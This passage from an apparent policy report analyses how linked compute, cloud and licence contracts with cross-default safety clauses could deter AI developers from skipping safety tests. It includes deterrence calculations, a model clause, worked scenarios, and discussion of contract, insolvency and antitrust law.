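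The models also came back in stages. A group of government-approved organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in the week before the controls ended (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). General access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, 2026). A safety clause could similarly restore access for essential users once a model passes the most important test, and for everyone else once it passes the rest.

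#### How a halt on new training would work

Lenders already have a similar penalty. Schwarcz gives the example of a borrower that has used $200,000 of a $300,000 commitment when an event of default occurs. The lender can usually refuse to provide the remaining $100,000. Likewise, a developer that had received 200,000 of the 300,000 chips it ordered would keep those chips but wait for the rest. Some loan agreements let lenders stop new lending as soon as a default occurs, before any grace period ends. Because a sudden loss of credit can ruin a firm, a safety clause should halt new supply only after milder steps have failed or for a knowing breach.

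Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models how a developer divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. In the model's main scenario, computing power doubles every six months, and the speed of research grows with the square root of the power devoted to it. If that growth halted for six months, the developer would end the halt with half the research computing power it had planned, and its research would be about 29% slower. That would hurt the developer in a close race, but it wouldn't stop its work.

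The halt also slows research, which gives people more time to learn how to make each generation of models safe but prolongs the world's exposure to that generation's risks. It could stop safety research too. Gan notes that outsiders find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, so an exemption for safety work would be easy to abuse. The developer could instead set aside a fixed share of its existing chips for safety research before any breach occurs, and an auditor could check that the share doesn't shrink during a halt.

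Enforcement is hard because developers can move work between suppliers. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool". If one supplier refused to support new training, a developer could serve its customers from that supplier's chips and train on someone else's. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that customers can also move to providers in less regulated countries, and that a cloud provider has no control over chips the customer runs on its own premises. The halt in every linked contract therefore has to cover the developer's total training capacity, and the developer has to report that total to the auditor.

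A provider can check part of the report. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with little traffic to the internet. In one study they cite, software identified with 95% accuracy which of ten AI model designs a job used. They warn that real data centres are more varied and that even a 5% error rate might be too high. Training has also become harder to recognise since they wrote. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from the results, so much of the computing goes into running the model, as it does when the model serves users.

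Developers will probably resist a contractual requirement to halt development, because it would go beyond what most of them had publicly promised by 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that year that most of the twelve frameworks it assessed had no clear, binding commitment to halt development if safety measures proved insufficient. No framework scored above 50% on this point, and eight scored 25% or less.

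#### What happens to users after a termination

Users need not lose service even if a large supplier terminates its contract. Gan calculates from one frontier lab's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing was not for serving paying customers. A developer with the same split that lost a quarter of its computing power could still serve all its customers by reducing everything else from 73% to 48% of the original total, a cut of about a third. If all the other computing had been for capability research, that research would slow by about 19% under Gan's square-root rule.

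The developer might prefer to reduce service to its customers and keep training. The contract could rule this out by requiring the developer to maintain service to existing users for as long as it has enough chips.

### How large does the penalty have to be?

A simple example shows what linking the contracts adds. All the figures are assumptions, because nobody has data on clauses that don't yet exist.

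Suppose terminating a developer's compute contract would cost it $5 billion, its cloud contract $3 billion and its licence $2 billion. These are net losses, including the expense of finding replacements and the business lost in the meantime. Suppose also that a breach triggers the clause 60% of the time, because some breaches go unnoticed, and that a developer that keeps its promises still faces a false trigger 5% of the time.

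> Deterrence = (60% − 5%) × loss from termination

The formula subtracts the 5% because a developer that faces some risk of punishment whatever it does has less reason to behave.

| Contracts at risk | Loss from termination | Deterrence | Expected loss for a developer that complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | $2bn | $1.1bn | $0.1bn |
| Cloud | $3bn | $1.65bn | $0.15bn |
| Compute | $5bn | $2.75bn | $0.25bn |
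| Compute and licence | $7bn | $3.85bn | $0.35bn |
| All three | $10bn | $5.5bn | $0.5bn |

If the developer could gain $3 billion by releasing an untested model before its rivals, no single contract would be enough to deter it, but all three together would be more than enough. However, the three together also make a compliant developer's expected loss five times as high as with the licence alone, and it gets nothing in return.

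The combined loss may not equal the sum of the separate losses. A developer without computing power might be unable to supply the licensee anyway, so losing the licence as well would cost it less than $2 billion. Losing everything at once could also bankrupt the company, which would do much more harm to its employees and users.

#### Most triggers could be false

If breaches are rare, most triggers of a cross-default clause can be false even when the assessment is right about most developers. Suppose 200 of 4,000 developers (5%) breach their commitments, and 120 of them trigger the clause. If 190 of the 3,800 developers that comply also trigger it, only 120 of the 310 triggers, or 39%, are correct.

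If the false-trigger rate fell to 0.5%, only 19 compliant developers would trigger the clause and 86% of triggers would be true. A second check could achieve that rate. Suppose a panel reviews every finding and upholds nine in ten of the true ones and one in ten of the false ones. The chance of termination falls from 60% to 54% after a breach, and from 5% to 0.5% for a compliant developer. Deterrence barely changes, at $5.35 billion, while the compliant developer's expected loss drops from $500 million to $50 million. The panel would help less if it relied on the same bad evidence as the original finding.

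The linked contracts should share one finding on whether the developer is in breach. If three counterparties each made an independent finding, and any one of them could put all the contracts in default, a compliant developer's chance of a false trigger would rise from 5% to 14%. A true breach would also be more likely to trigger the clause, but only about a quarter of triggers would come from true breaches.

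#### Waivers weaken the threat

In the example so far, every counterparty terminates when it can. If each waives its right 80% of the time, perhaps because it wants to keep the developer's business, the average loss falls from $10 billion to $2 billion. Deterrence falls to $1.1 billion, no more than a licence provides when its holder never waives. Deterrence outweighs the $3 billion gain only if the counterparties waive no more than about 45% of the time.

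Cross-acceleration would weaken the threat further. If the cloud provider and the licensee could act only after the compute supplier had terminated, and each still waived 80% of the time, deterrence would fall to $0.66 billion.

A smaller penalty that applies automatically can work better than a large one that counterparties usually waive. Suppose the developer must withdraw its untested model whenever the clause applies, and that this removes half the $3 billion gain. With a 60% chance of being caught, the average gain from a breach falls to $2.1 billion. An automatic halt on new training that cost the developer $4 billion would provide $2.2 billion of deterrence, just enough to prevent the breach without terminating any contracts. Whether a halt would cost that much depends on its length and on how close competitors are. The calculation leaves out the sales that a compliant developer would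 lose if the clause wrongly forced it to withdraw a model.

### A model clause

The following clause would appear in every linked contract. It uses the parties' agreed definitions of Covered Model, Safety Default and Linked Contract, including the exception for accidental breaches that the developer reports promptly.

> 1. **Late documents.** If the Developer misses a deadline in Schedule 4, it has 30 days after notice to deliver the document. It commits a Safety Default if it fails to do so or misses a third deadline in twelve months.
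>
> 2. **Findings.** A Safety Default under any Linked Contract takes effect under this Agreement when the Developer admits it or the Panel confirms it (a "Finding"). An allegation entitles a Counterparty only to ask the Auditor to investigate.
>
> 3. **Withdrawal and cure.** If the Developer cannot give the Auditor the records of a required test within five business days of a request, it shall withdraw the model within 48 hours. It has 30 days after a Finding to complete the test and apply any safeguards the result requires or, for any other Safety Default, to carry out the Auditor's plan.
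>
> 4. **Automatic steps.** From the Finding until cure, the Auditor shall review the Developer's recent releases at the Developer's expense, and the Developer shall pay a surcharge of 10% of its fees into the Audit Fund. If the Developer has not cured after 30 days, no Counterparty shall supply it with new training capacity until it does. After a knowing breach, this halt starts at once and lasts at least 60 days.
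>
> 5. **Termination.** If the Developer has not cured within 90 days of the Finding, any Counterparty may terminate on 60 days' notice, whether or not another Counterparty has done so.

The periods and the surcharge are starting points for negotiation. A developer that could gain a lot from a few weeks' lead should face a longer halt.

#### A late report

A developer's Risk Report is due on 1 February. The cloud provider sends a notice on 3 February, and the report arrives on 14 February, within the thirty-day cure period, so the default is cured and the other counterparties have no right to act. Under a plain cross-default clause with no cure period, all three counterparties could have terminated on 2 February.

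If the developer never delivered the report, that failure would become a Safety Default on 5 March. The auditor could then find out whether the developer was hiding anything by not delivering it.

#### A confirmed skipped evaluation

The developer releases a model without running its biological-weapons test. Three days later, the cloud provider notices that the certificate doesn't give a date for the test and asks the auditor to investigate. The auditor requests the records, but the developer has none.

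| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer releases the model |
| 3 | The auditor requests the test records |
| 10 | The deadline for the records passes |
| 12 | The developer has withdrawn the model; its other models keep running |
| 14 | The developer admits the breach, so the review and the surcharge begin |
| 28 | The developer completes the test and the model passes |

If the omission was an accident, the case ends on day 28. The developer has lost about two weeks of sales and paid for the review. With fees of $1.25 billion a month, it has also paid a surcharge of roughly $60 million.

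If emails show that an executive skipped the test to beat a rival, the halt on new training capacity runs from day 14 to day 74, even though the model has since passed the test. In Gan's scenario, sixty days without new chips would leave the developer's research about 11% slower than planned. The drafter has to judge whether that slowdown outweighs the advantage of twelve days on the market. It might not, if customers who signed up in those twelve days stayed for years.

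If the developer refuses to run the test at all, the halt starts by day 44. The counterparties may give notice of termination from day 104, and their contracts end on day 164 at the earliest. These periods can be long because the model is off the market from day 12.

#### A rival's unproved allegation

An employee of a rival emails the cloud provider and the licensee to say that the developer skipped the test, but attaches no evidence. The licensee has been looking for a way out of its minimum payments because the rival's model is cheaper. It can only request an investigation under the model clause, whereas it might have tried to terminate that day under a clause based on "reasonable belief". The developer hands over its test logs within five business days, the auditor confirms that they are complete, and the company that requested the investigation pays for it.

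If the developer can't produce the logs, it has to withdraw the model, whatever the rival's motives were. But if the email had claimed that the developer ran the test badly, the auditor could have confirmed only that the test took place, and the clause would have let the developer keep selling the model even if the rival was right.

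## Whether courts and competition law would allow the clause

A developer about to lose a data centre under the model clause will probably ask a court to stop the termination. A solvent developer will argue that termination is far too harsh a response to one missed test, while a bankrupt one will argue that it cannot survive without the contract. Either may accuse its suppliers of an illegal boycott if several of them leave at once.

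### Harsh remedies for small breaches

The leading American case is Graf v. Hope Building, which New York's highest court decided in 1930. As Schwarcz recounts it, a company's secretary miscalculated an interest payment, and the president signed a cheque that was $401.87 too small. By the time the secretary noticed, the president had left for Europe and nobody else could sign. The secretary told the lender that the rest would follow when the president came home. Before that happened, the lender demanded the whole loan and began foreclosure, and it refused the missing money when the company offered it.

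Four of the seven judges let the lender go ahead because it had done nothing unconscionable. Judge O'Brien wrote that courts are "not at liberty to revise while professing to construe" a contract. Chief Judge Cardozo and two colleagues dissented. Cardozo would have forgiven a trifling shortfall caused by a mistake, at least where the lender had noticed the mistake and kept quiet to profit from it.

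Graf concerned a missed payment, but later courts applied it to secondary defaults such as failing to pay property tax or keep a building in good repair. In 1947 a New York court upheld a demand for early repayment because a borrower had broken an agreement to buy petroleum products for sale on a particular property. A landlord could cite that case to show that a promise about how a company runs its business can support a severe remedy.

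Most American decisions enforce the contract as written. Schwarcz cites a survey in which courts favoured strict enforcement over relief for borrowers by almost three to one. Judges in the majority reason that lenders assess their risks when they lend, and that a duty to be lenient would lead to more lawsuits. Judges in the minority have refused strict enforcement on several grounds, which would not all affect a safety clause in the same way.

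| Why a court refused | Example or source | Effect on a clause about skipped tests |
|---|---|---|
| The borrower never really bargained for the term | Standard wording that even sophisticated firms may overlook | Little, if the developer's lawyers negotiated the clause |
| The breach did no real harm | An 1891 case in which the borrower quickly cured a late, minor default | Helps a developer whose model later passes the test |
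| The loss is out of proportion to the breach | The Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American law | Helps a developer that would go bankrupt |
| Enforcement would hurt the public | A 1991 order that stopped a lender from accelerating over late audited accounts | Could help either side |

The Restatement makes an exception if the broken condition was "a material part of the agreed exchange". A drafter can prepare for that argument:

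> The Developer's compliance with Schedule 1 is a material part of what the Provider receives under this Agreement. The Provider would not have agreed to the price and term without it.

The wording will help only if it is believable. If the provider offered the same price to customers without a safety clause, the developer's lawyers will point this out.

Courts are also more likely to allow the clause if it requires notice. In K.M.C. v. Irving Trust (1985), a federal appeals court held that a lender's duty of good faith required it to warn a borrower before cutting off a credit line, unless it had a valid business reason not to. The model clause gives a developer 90 days after a finding to cure the breach, followed by 60 days' notice, so it would be hard for the developer to argue that it wasn't warned.

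### Whose harm counts?

Schwarcz proposes four criteria for deciding when courts should enforce a severe remedy: good faith, reasonableness, economic efficiency and harm to others.

The Uniform Commercial Code defines good faith as honesty and "reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing". A provider that enforced the clause against one customer but ignored the same breach by a more profitable one would struggle to show either. To decide what is reasonable, courts often hear experts on what is normal in the industry. No industry custom exists yet for safety defaults, so a judge would probably rely heavily on the steps set out in the contract.

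Schwarcz considers a contract efficient if its total gains exceed its total losses, no matter who gains or loses. A contract that benefits both parties can therefore be inefficient if it harms outsiders more. Schwarcz would limit freedom of contract when it could seriously hurt members of the public, who can't negotiate protection for themselves, especially when a cheaper remedy would work. He is thinking of the employees and towns that suffer when a lender bankrupts a firm over late accounts.

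People outside the contract can be harmed whether or not a safety clause is enforced. Suppose ending a compute contract would cost the developer's users and employees $2 billion, while the untested model has a one-in-10,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm from the model is $100 million, so termination would do twenty times as much damage as it could prevent. Withdrawing the model until it passes its test might cost users $20 million, which would easily be worthwhile. On these invented figures, Schwarcz's criterion supports the early steps of the model clause and counts against the last step, termination. The case for termination is weaker still because ending a lease doesn't take the model off the market.

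The evidence would also favour the developer, which could prove the first figure with payrolls and hospital contracts, whereas nobody can prove a one-in-10,000 chance. The provider's best reply may be to cite the developer's own safety framework. If the developer has published a warning that a capability could cause a catastrophe, it can't easily tell a judge that testing for that capability is a technicality.

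### When does a payment become a penalty?

English courts won't enforce a penalty, and in 2015 the UK Supreme Court redefined what counts as one in Cavendish v Makdessi. Makdessi had sold control of an advertising business and promised not to compete with it. When he broke the promise, the contract let the buyer withhold the remaining instalments of the price and buy his other shares cheaply. The court upheld both provisions and ruled that a clause is a penalty only if the burden on the party in breach is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in seeing the promise kept. The buyer had such an interest because it had paid for goodwill that a disloyal seller could destroy.

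In a case the court decided at the same time, a driver had overstayed a two-hour limit in a free car park and challenged an £85 charge. The company running the car park had lost nothing, but it won because the court accepted that it had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available for shoppers and in paying for the scheme.

The parking case is more useful for a cloud provider because the provider, like the parking company, loses nothing directly when the other side breaks the rule, in this case when a developer skips a test. The provider could point to its reputation, the risk of lawsuits and any safety promises it has made itself. The court also presumed that well-advised parties with similar bargaining power are the best judges of what is legitimate. A well-known cloud company could therefore probably defend a moderate surcharge. A fund that only finances chips would have a weaker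 case, since few people would blame it for a disaster. No English court appears to have decided whether a company has a legitimate interest in the safety of strangers for its own sake, so the contract should also record the provider's more ordinary reasons.

The surcharge in the model clause is 10% of the developer's fees. English courts have long accepted small increases in interest after a default because a borrower in default is riskier to lend to, but Schwarcz warns that they might treat default interest for a secondary default as a penalty.

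American courts may be less willing to enforce the surcharge. They usually enforce an agreed sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, and a provider's loss from a skipped test may be close to zero. They have been more willing to enforce default interest on loans. One New York bankruptcy court accepted that a borrower owed it for failing to keep a valid liquor licence, which resembles an AI developer letting a safety certificate lapse. A drafter could also set a higher ordinary price and offer a discount to developers with a current certificate. Losing a discount looks less like a punishment, though judges in both countries can consider how a term works in practice, whatever the contract calls it.

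Termination raises fewer penalty problems, because a supplier that ends a contract isn't demanding a payment. But an English tenant can ask a court for relief from forfeiture, which would let it back into the building. For most breaches other than unpaid rent, the landlord must also serve a statutory notice first. A customer that only buys cloud services generally has neither protection, so a data-centre lease may be harder to end than a cloud contract with identical safety terms.

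English law can also limit the exit payment. Under Financings v Baldock (1963), an owner that ends a hire contract over a fairly minor breach can recover the payments already due but not the future rent, and a clause demanding that rent anyway may be a penalty. Drafters usually avoid this by calling the promise a "condition", meaning a term so important that any breach justifies ending the contract. A drafter should do this for the tests in Schedule 1 but not for reporting deadlines.

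Some continental courts have more power to intervene. French judges can reduce a manifestly excessive penalty without either side asking, and the parties can't remove this power by contract. German law generally doesn't let a merchant ask for a reduction, but its courts apply strict fairness rules to standard terms even between companies. A German court could therefore strike out a safety clause that a provider used for all its customers.

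The parties can avoid much of this by choosing New York or English law to govern the contract, but they can't avoid insolvency or competition law so easily.

### When the developer is insolvent

Many contracts let one side leave if the other becomes bankrupt. The US Bankruptcy Code makes most of these clauses unenforceable, with exceptions for loans and certain financial contracts. This rule doesn't directly affect a safety default, which has nothing to do with insolvency. But suppose the lease lists bankruptcy as an event of default, and the cloud contract's cross-default clause covers any event of default under the lease. The rule could then apply, because the cloud provider would be trying to leave over the bankruptcy. This is another reason to limit the cross-default clause to safety defaults.

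A bankruptcy filing also suspends most attempts to terminate, whatever the reason, so it matters whether a supplier gave notice before the filing. In the earlier example of a developer that refuses to run its test, suppliers may give notice from day 104, and their contracts end 60 days later. If the developer files for bankruptcy on day 120, a supplier that gave notice on day 104 can probably still leave on day 164, because American courts have often held that a filing doesn't stop a notice period that is already running. It may not be able to if the developer still has a right to cure. A supplier that hadn't given notice before the filing would need the court's permission to terminate.

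British law is stricter in some ways. Since 2020, a supplier of goods or services generally can't terminate because its customer has entered an insolvency process. It also can't use a right to terminate that it had before the process began but didn't use. A court can let the supplier terminate if continuing the supply would cause it hardship, but danger to the public doesn't obviously count as hardship to a cloud company. The supplier can still act on a breach that happens after the process begins.

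The law firm Williams Mullen's *Enforceability of Cross-Default Clauses in Bankruptcy* (2019) explains, for landlords, a further problem with linking separate contracts in bankruptcy. A bankrupt American company can keep its good contracts and reject its bad ones. If it keeps a contract, it must accept all the terms and normally cure any defaults. Rejecting a contract counts as a breach.

Suppose a bankrupt AI developer wants to keep a cheap data-centre lease and reject an expensive cloud contract. Rejection would breach the cloud contract, and a general cross-default clause in the lease would make that breach a default under the lease too. The developer might then have to pay the cloud provider to keep the lease. Courts dislike this result. One federal appeals court called such clauses "inherently suspect", and a New York bankruptcy court objected to using them to extract priority payments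 under an unrelated agreement.

Judges ask whether the parties intended the contracts to be one indivisible deal. Even if they did, a court may refuse to enforce the cross-default clause when the landlord would suffer no substantial economic harm without it, according to Williams Mullen. A landlord whose only complaint was an untested AI model would have difficulty showing such harm.

True cross-default is likely to be the weakest of the three designs in bankruptcy. The best protection is to put a safety covenant in every contract, as the common-trigger design does. A developer that keeps its lease must then also keep the lease's own promise to test its models, and the landlord doesn't need to rely on a breach of the developer's contract with someone else.

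A supplier with several contracts could also combine them into one deal with a single price, as SpaceX could with its two Anthropic agreements. Amazon and Google couldn't credibly combine their contracts with each other's, and they would be unwise to try, because evidence that rival suppliers had done so would help anyone suing them for an illegal agreement.

### Could suppliers face a boycott claim?

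Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts treat the most plainly harmful agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, which means they don't consider whether the agreements had good effects. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

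Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery (1985) is the leading case on boycotts. A buying cooperative had expelled an office-supply retailer without a hearing. The Supreme Court declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its members needed to compete. In NYNEX v. Discon (1998), the court limited the rule that boycotts are automatically illegal to agreements between direct competitors.

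AI suppliers have reason to worry about these tests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with each other. The shortage of alternatives that makes their threat effective also helps a developer argue that it can't compete without them. The developer's case would be stronger if the suppliers also sold rival models, as Google does.

Evidence that the scheme improves safety might not protect it from an antitrust challenge. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap work would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, because the Sherman Act doesn't allow a defence that competition itself is harmful. An expert who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that this decision may stop courts and agencies from weighing safety benefits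 against harm to competition.

A clause that relies on an outside certificate can still create antitrust risk. In Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas association had refused its burner a seal of approval, and that gas companies then wouldn't supply gas to anyone who used the burner. It also alleged that the tests weren't objective and that its competitors had influenced them. The Supreme Court let the case proceed. An AI assessor should therefore use written standards and keep the developer's rivals out of its decisions.

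#### Separate clauses or a joint scheme

The safest arrangement is for each supplier to negotiate its own clause with the developer and decide alone whether to use it. American law generally lets a company choose its customers, even if it announces its conditions in advance.

| | Separately negotiated clauses | A joint scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the agreement | The developer and each supplier | The suppliers with one another |
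| Likely legal test | Rule of reason | Possibly illegal per se if the suppliers compete and have market power |
| Who decides to terminate | Each supplier | The suppliers together |
| Most damaging evidence | Talks between suppliers, or a supplier that signs only if its rivals do | The agreement itself |
| Main weakness in practice | A supplier can waive its right | A lawsuit could end the whole scheme |

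Using separate contracts may not protect suppliers from a finding that they agreed with one another. In Interstate Circuit v. United States (1939), a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all of them as recipients and asking each to impose the same restrictions on other cinemas. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court allowed the inference that they had agreed with one another, since each knew that the plan needed the others to take part. Identical clauses that name the other suppliers could look like similar evidence of an agreement.

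The suppliers would have one advantage over the distributors, because the developer would have agreed to the clause. But its consent may not bind its customers. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports the claim that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers. Subscribers could make the same complaint if suppliers jointly halted a developer's training.

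Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs don't claim the safety concerns are fake. They have no leaked emails and rely on public statements and press reports. Anthropic's chief executive had written that some safety discussions would need an antitrust waiver, and the plaintiffs treat this as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They want triple damages and an injunction. The allegations remain unproved, but suppliers that announced a joint safety scheme at a press conference would give future plaintiffs similar evidence.

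The riskiest part of the model clause is the automatic halt, because every supplier promises not to provide new training capacity. Felstead warns that a coordinated pause between AI developers could count as a restriction on output, a classic violation. The halt would be safer as a promise by the developer:

> During a halt, the Developer shall not order, accept or use new training capacity from any supplier.

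Under this version, no supplier promises to turn the developer away. A court could still examine the restriction because it affects the developer's dealings with other suppliers, but it would be more likely to apply the rule of reason. The shared panel should decide only whether a breach has occurred and when the developer has cured it. Each supplier should decide for itself whether to leave, without discussing the choice with the others.

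#### Guidance and proposed exemptions

American companies have little official guidance on such schemes. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They began considering a replacement in February 2026 and took comments until 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). No final version seems to have appeared by December.

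Congress has considered an antitrust exemption for AI. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill while it was still being negotiated. A separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), addresses how antitrust law applies to sharing information about the risks of frontier models. Google supports it, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Neither proposal appears to have become law.

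Even a new exemption might not protect companies that jointly cut off a developer. The draft exemption in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) covers companies that exchange "information or assistance" about AI security risks, including to coordinate delays. Refusing to supply a developer is not obviously either. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Felstead suggests as a model, expressly does not permit boycotts.

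Officials have also been sceptical of the industry's requests. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. The Trump administration has called the bid for exemptions "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The EU's antitrust chief has argued that competition itself reduces AI risk (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). Companies in the EU can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for illegal agreements.

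Suppliers that want more certainty can describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. A favourable letter doesn't prevent a private lawsuit. Several of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's contributors favoured such guidance over a formal exemption. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Shared testing standards seem much easier to defend under antitrust law than a joint decision to cut off a customer.

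### Telling the other counterparties

A supplier that learns of a breach may have promised to keep it secret. Confidentiality clauses usually allow disclosures that the law requires, but a promise to inform another supplier isn't such a requirement. A supplier that reports the breach anyway could owe the developer damages, even if the report is true.

English courts sometimes excuse a disclosure in the public interest. In Lion Laboratories v Evans (1985), the Court of Appeal let a newspaper publish internal documents that cast doubt on the accuracy of a breathalyser used by the police. A cloud provider with evidence of a dangerous model could make a similar argument. But the provider would be taking a considerable risk, because a court might think it should have gone to a regulator instead of a commercial rival.

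Competition law limits these conversations too. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that US agencies are still watching exchanges of information between competitors, including exchanges through third parties. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about attempts to copy their models, but didn't know how much they could lawfully share. A default notice that revealed a developer's prices, its spare computing capacity or the release date of its next model would be much harder to defend than one that reported only the breach.

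Default notices can also affect share prices. If a developer is publicly traded, a supplier that learns of an unannounced safety default may have to stop trading the developer's shares until the news is public. Some suppliers also invest in developers, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic.

The drafter can deal with most of these problems by giving the developer the same limited duty to report in every linked contract:

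> Within two business days of a Finding, the Developer shall send each Counterparty a notice stating the duty breached, the level of the breach and its date. If the Developer fails to do so, the Panel shall send the notice. The notice shall not disclose prices, capacity or unreleased products. No duty of confidentiality in a Linked Contract prevents the notice, and each Counterparty shall keep it confidential.

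## Whether the parties would sign the clause and enforce it

A hospital that buys an AI model can't tell whether the developer will run its safety tests next year. If the developer has publicly agreed that skipping a test would put its data centre and cloud contracts at risk, the hospital has more reason to trust it. A developer that expects to keep its promises risks little by signing the clause, and far less than one that doesn't, so signing is evidence of good intentions.

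In the earlier example with three linked contracts and a review panel, a compliant developer loses $50 million on average to false triggers. A developer that skips a test loses $5.4 billion on average if all three counterparties terminate whenever they can. If signing would attract $500 million of extra business, the compliant developer would sign, but one planning to skip tests would not. The developer would have to publish the clause to attract that business, because compute contracts are usually confidential.

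An insurer might also charge a developer less if the developer would lose its suppliers after an unsafe release. Rivals might rush their own tests a little less if they believe the developer will finish its tests.

But a developer that signs alone could fall behind. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". A developer could ask for the clause to take effect only once its main rivals had accepted similar terms, though its lawyers would have to make sure this didn't amount to an agreement between competitors.

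### When linking contracts strengthens the threat

*Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) examines when competing in several markets makes it easier for firms to keep prices high. A firm that undercuts its rival in one market may start a price war in all of them. High prices hurt customers, but the firm's choice resembles a developer's, because each can gain quickly by breaking an understanding and suffer for it later.

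Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, gives a simple version. Two firms split a market's profit equally. If one undercuts the other, it takes the whole profit once, and a price war then wipes out profits for good. The firms can keep prices high only if

> δ ≥ ½

where δ is the value today of a dollar of profit in the next period. Profits in a second market count for less, as they would if the firms met there half as often, so the condition is δ² ≥ ½, which requires δ to be at least 0.707. If undercutting in either market starts a price war in both, the firms can add the two conditions together:

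> δ + δ² ≥ 1

This holds whenever δ is at least 0.618. At 0.65, for example, the threat of a price war is stronger than necessary in the first market and too weak in the second, but the excess in the first makes up for the shortfall.

If the two markets were identical, linking them would add nothing, because the combined condition would be 2δ ≥ 1, which is the same as δ ≥ ½. Neubauer's *Multimarket Contact, Collusion and the Internal Structure of Firms* (1999) explains that a firm facing punishment in every market would cheat in every market, so its gains would grow along with its losses.

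A skipped safety test is different because the developer gains only once, however many contracts it puts at risk. Suppose skipping the test brings in $3 billion and each lost relationship costs the developer $2 billion.

| Case | Gain | Loss | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm cheats in one market | $3bn | $2bn | Yes |
| A firm cheats in two identical linked markets | $6bn | $4bn | Yes |
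| A developer skips one test with two linked contracts | $3bn | $4bn | No |

Linking identical contracts can therefore deter a safety breach even though linking identical markets doesn't help firms keep prices high. But Neubauer's point about cheating everywhere still applies, because a developer that has put all its contracts at risk by skipping one test has little more to lose by skipping the others. The clause should therefore lengthen the halt on new training capacity with each additional breach.

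The threat of losing several contracts at once may deter a developer more than the separate threats combined. Spagnolo (1999), in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, considers firms for which each extra dollar of profit matters less than the last, for example because of taxes or difficulty raising money. Losing two sources of income at once hurts such a firm more than the two losses would separately. A heavily indebted developer might survive losing one supplier but not three.

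For the clause to work, the person deciding whether to skip the test must also care about the contracts. Neubauer notes that large firms often leave decisions to divisional managers, who may ignore the effects on other divisions. A product manager whose bonus depends on a launch date might skip a test even if the company could lose a data centre as a result. The developer could reduce this risk by requiring its chief executive to approve every release of a Covered Model.

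False alarms give suppliers a reason to refuse to link their contracts. Thomas imagines two markets that each have a one-in-four chance of a bad period that looks like cheating. If the markets are separate, cooperation breaks down in both one time in sixteen. If a bad period in either market ends cooperation in both, that happens seven times in sixteen. A cloud provider with a trouble-free contract might not want to tie it to a lease whose landlord often complains. The model clause reduces this risk by making every counterparty wait for the same confirmed finding.

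### What each counterparty would gain

A lender loses money if its borrower weakens, so it has some reason to care about a breach that could lead to lawsuits or a regulator's order. A cloud provider, by contrast, receives the same monthly fee whether or not the developer runs its tests, and loses that fee if it terminates the contract.

| Counterparty | What it could gain by terminating | What it could lose | Likely response to a breach |
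|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | Repayment before the developer gets weaker | Interest, and part of the loan if the developer fails | Ask for collateral or a fee |
| Provider with spare servers | Very little | Its monthly income | Waive |
| Provider with a waiting list | A higher price from a new customer | Little | Terminate, or ask for more money |
| Provider that owns shares in the developer | Very little | Income and part of the value of its shares | Waive, and perhaps complain privately |
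| Provider that sells rival models | A weaker competitor | Its monthly income | Terminate if the rivalry matters more than the income |
| Business customer | Release from its minimum payments | A model its staff rely on | Leave if it has found a cheaper model |

The safety of the model hardly affects most of these decisions.

A provider's shares in the developer can outweigh every other consideration when it decides whether to enforce the clause. Suppose a provider owns 10% of a developer worth $500 billion, and terminating the contract would reduce the developer's value by 5%. The provider would lose $2.5 billion on its shares as well as the income from the contract. It would also lose money if an accident ruined the developer, so it might press the developer to run the test, but probably without using the clause.

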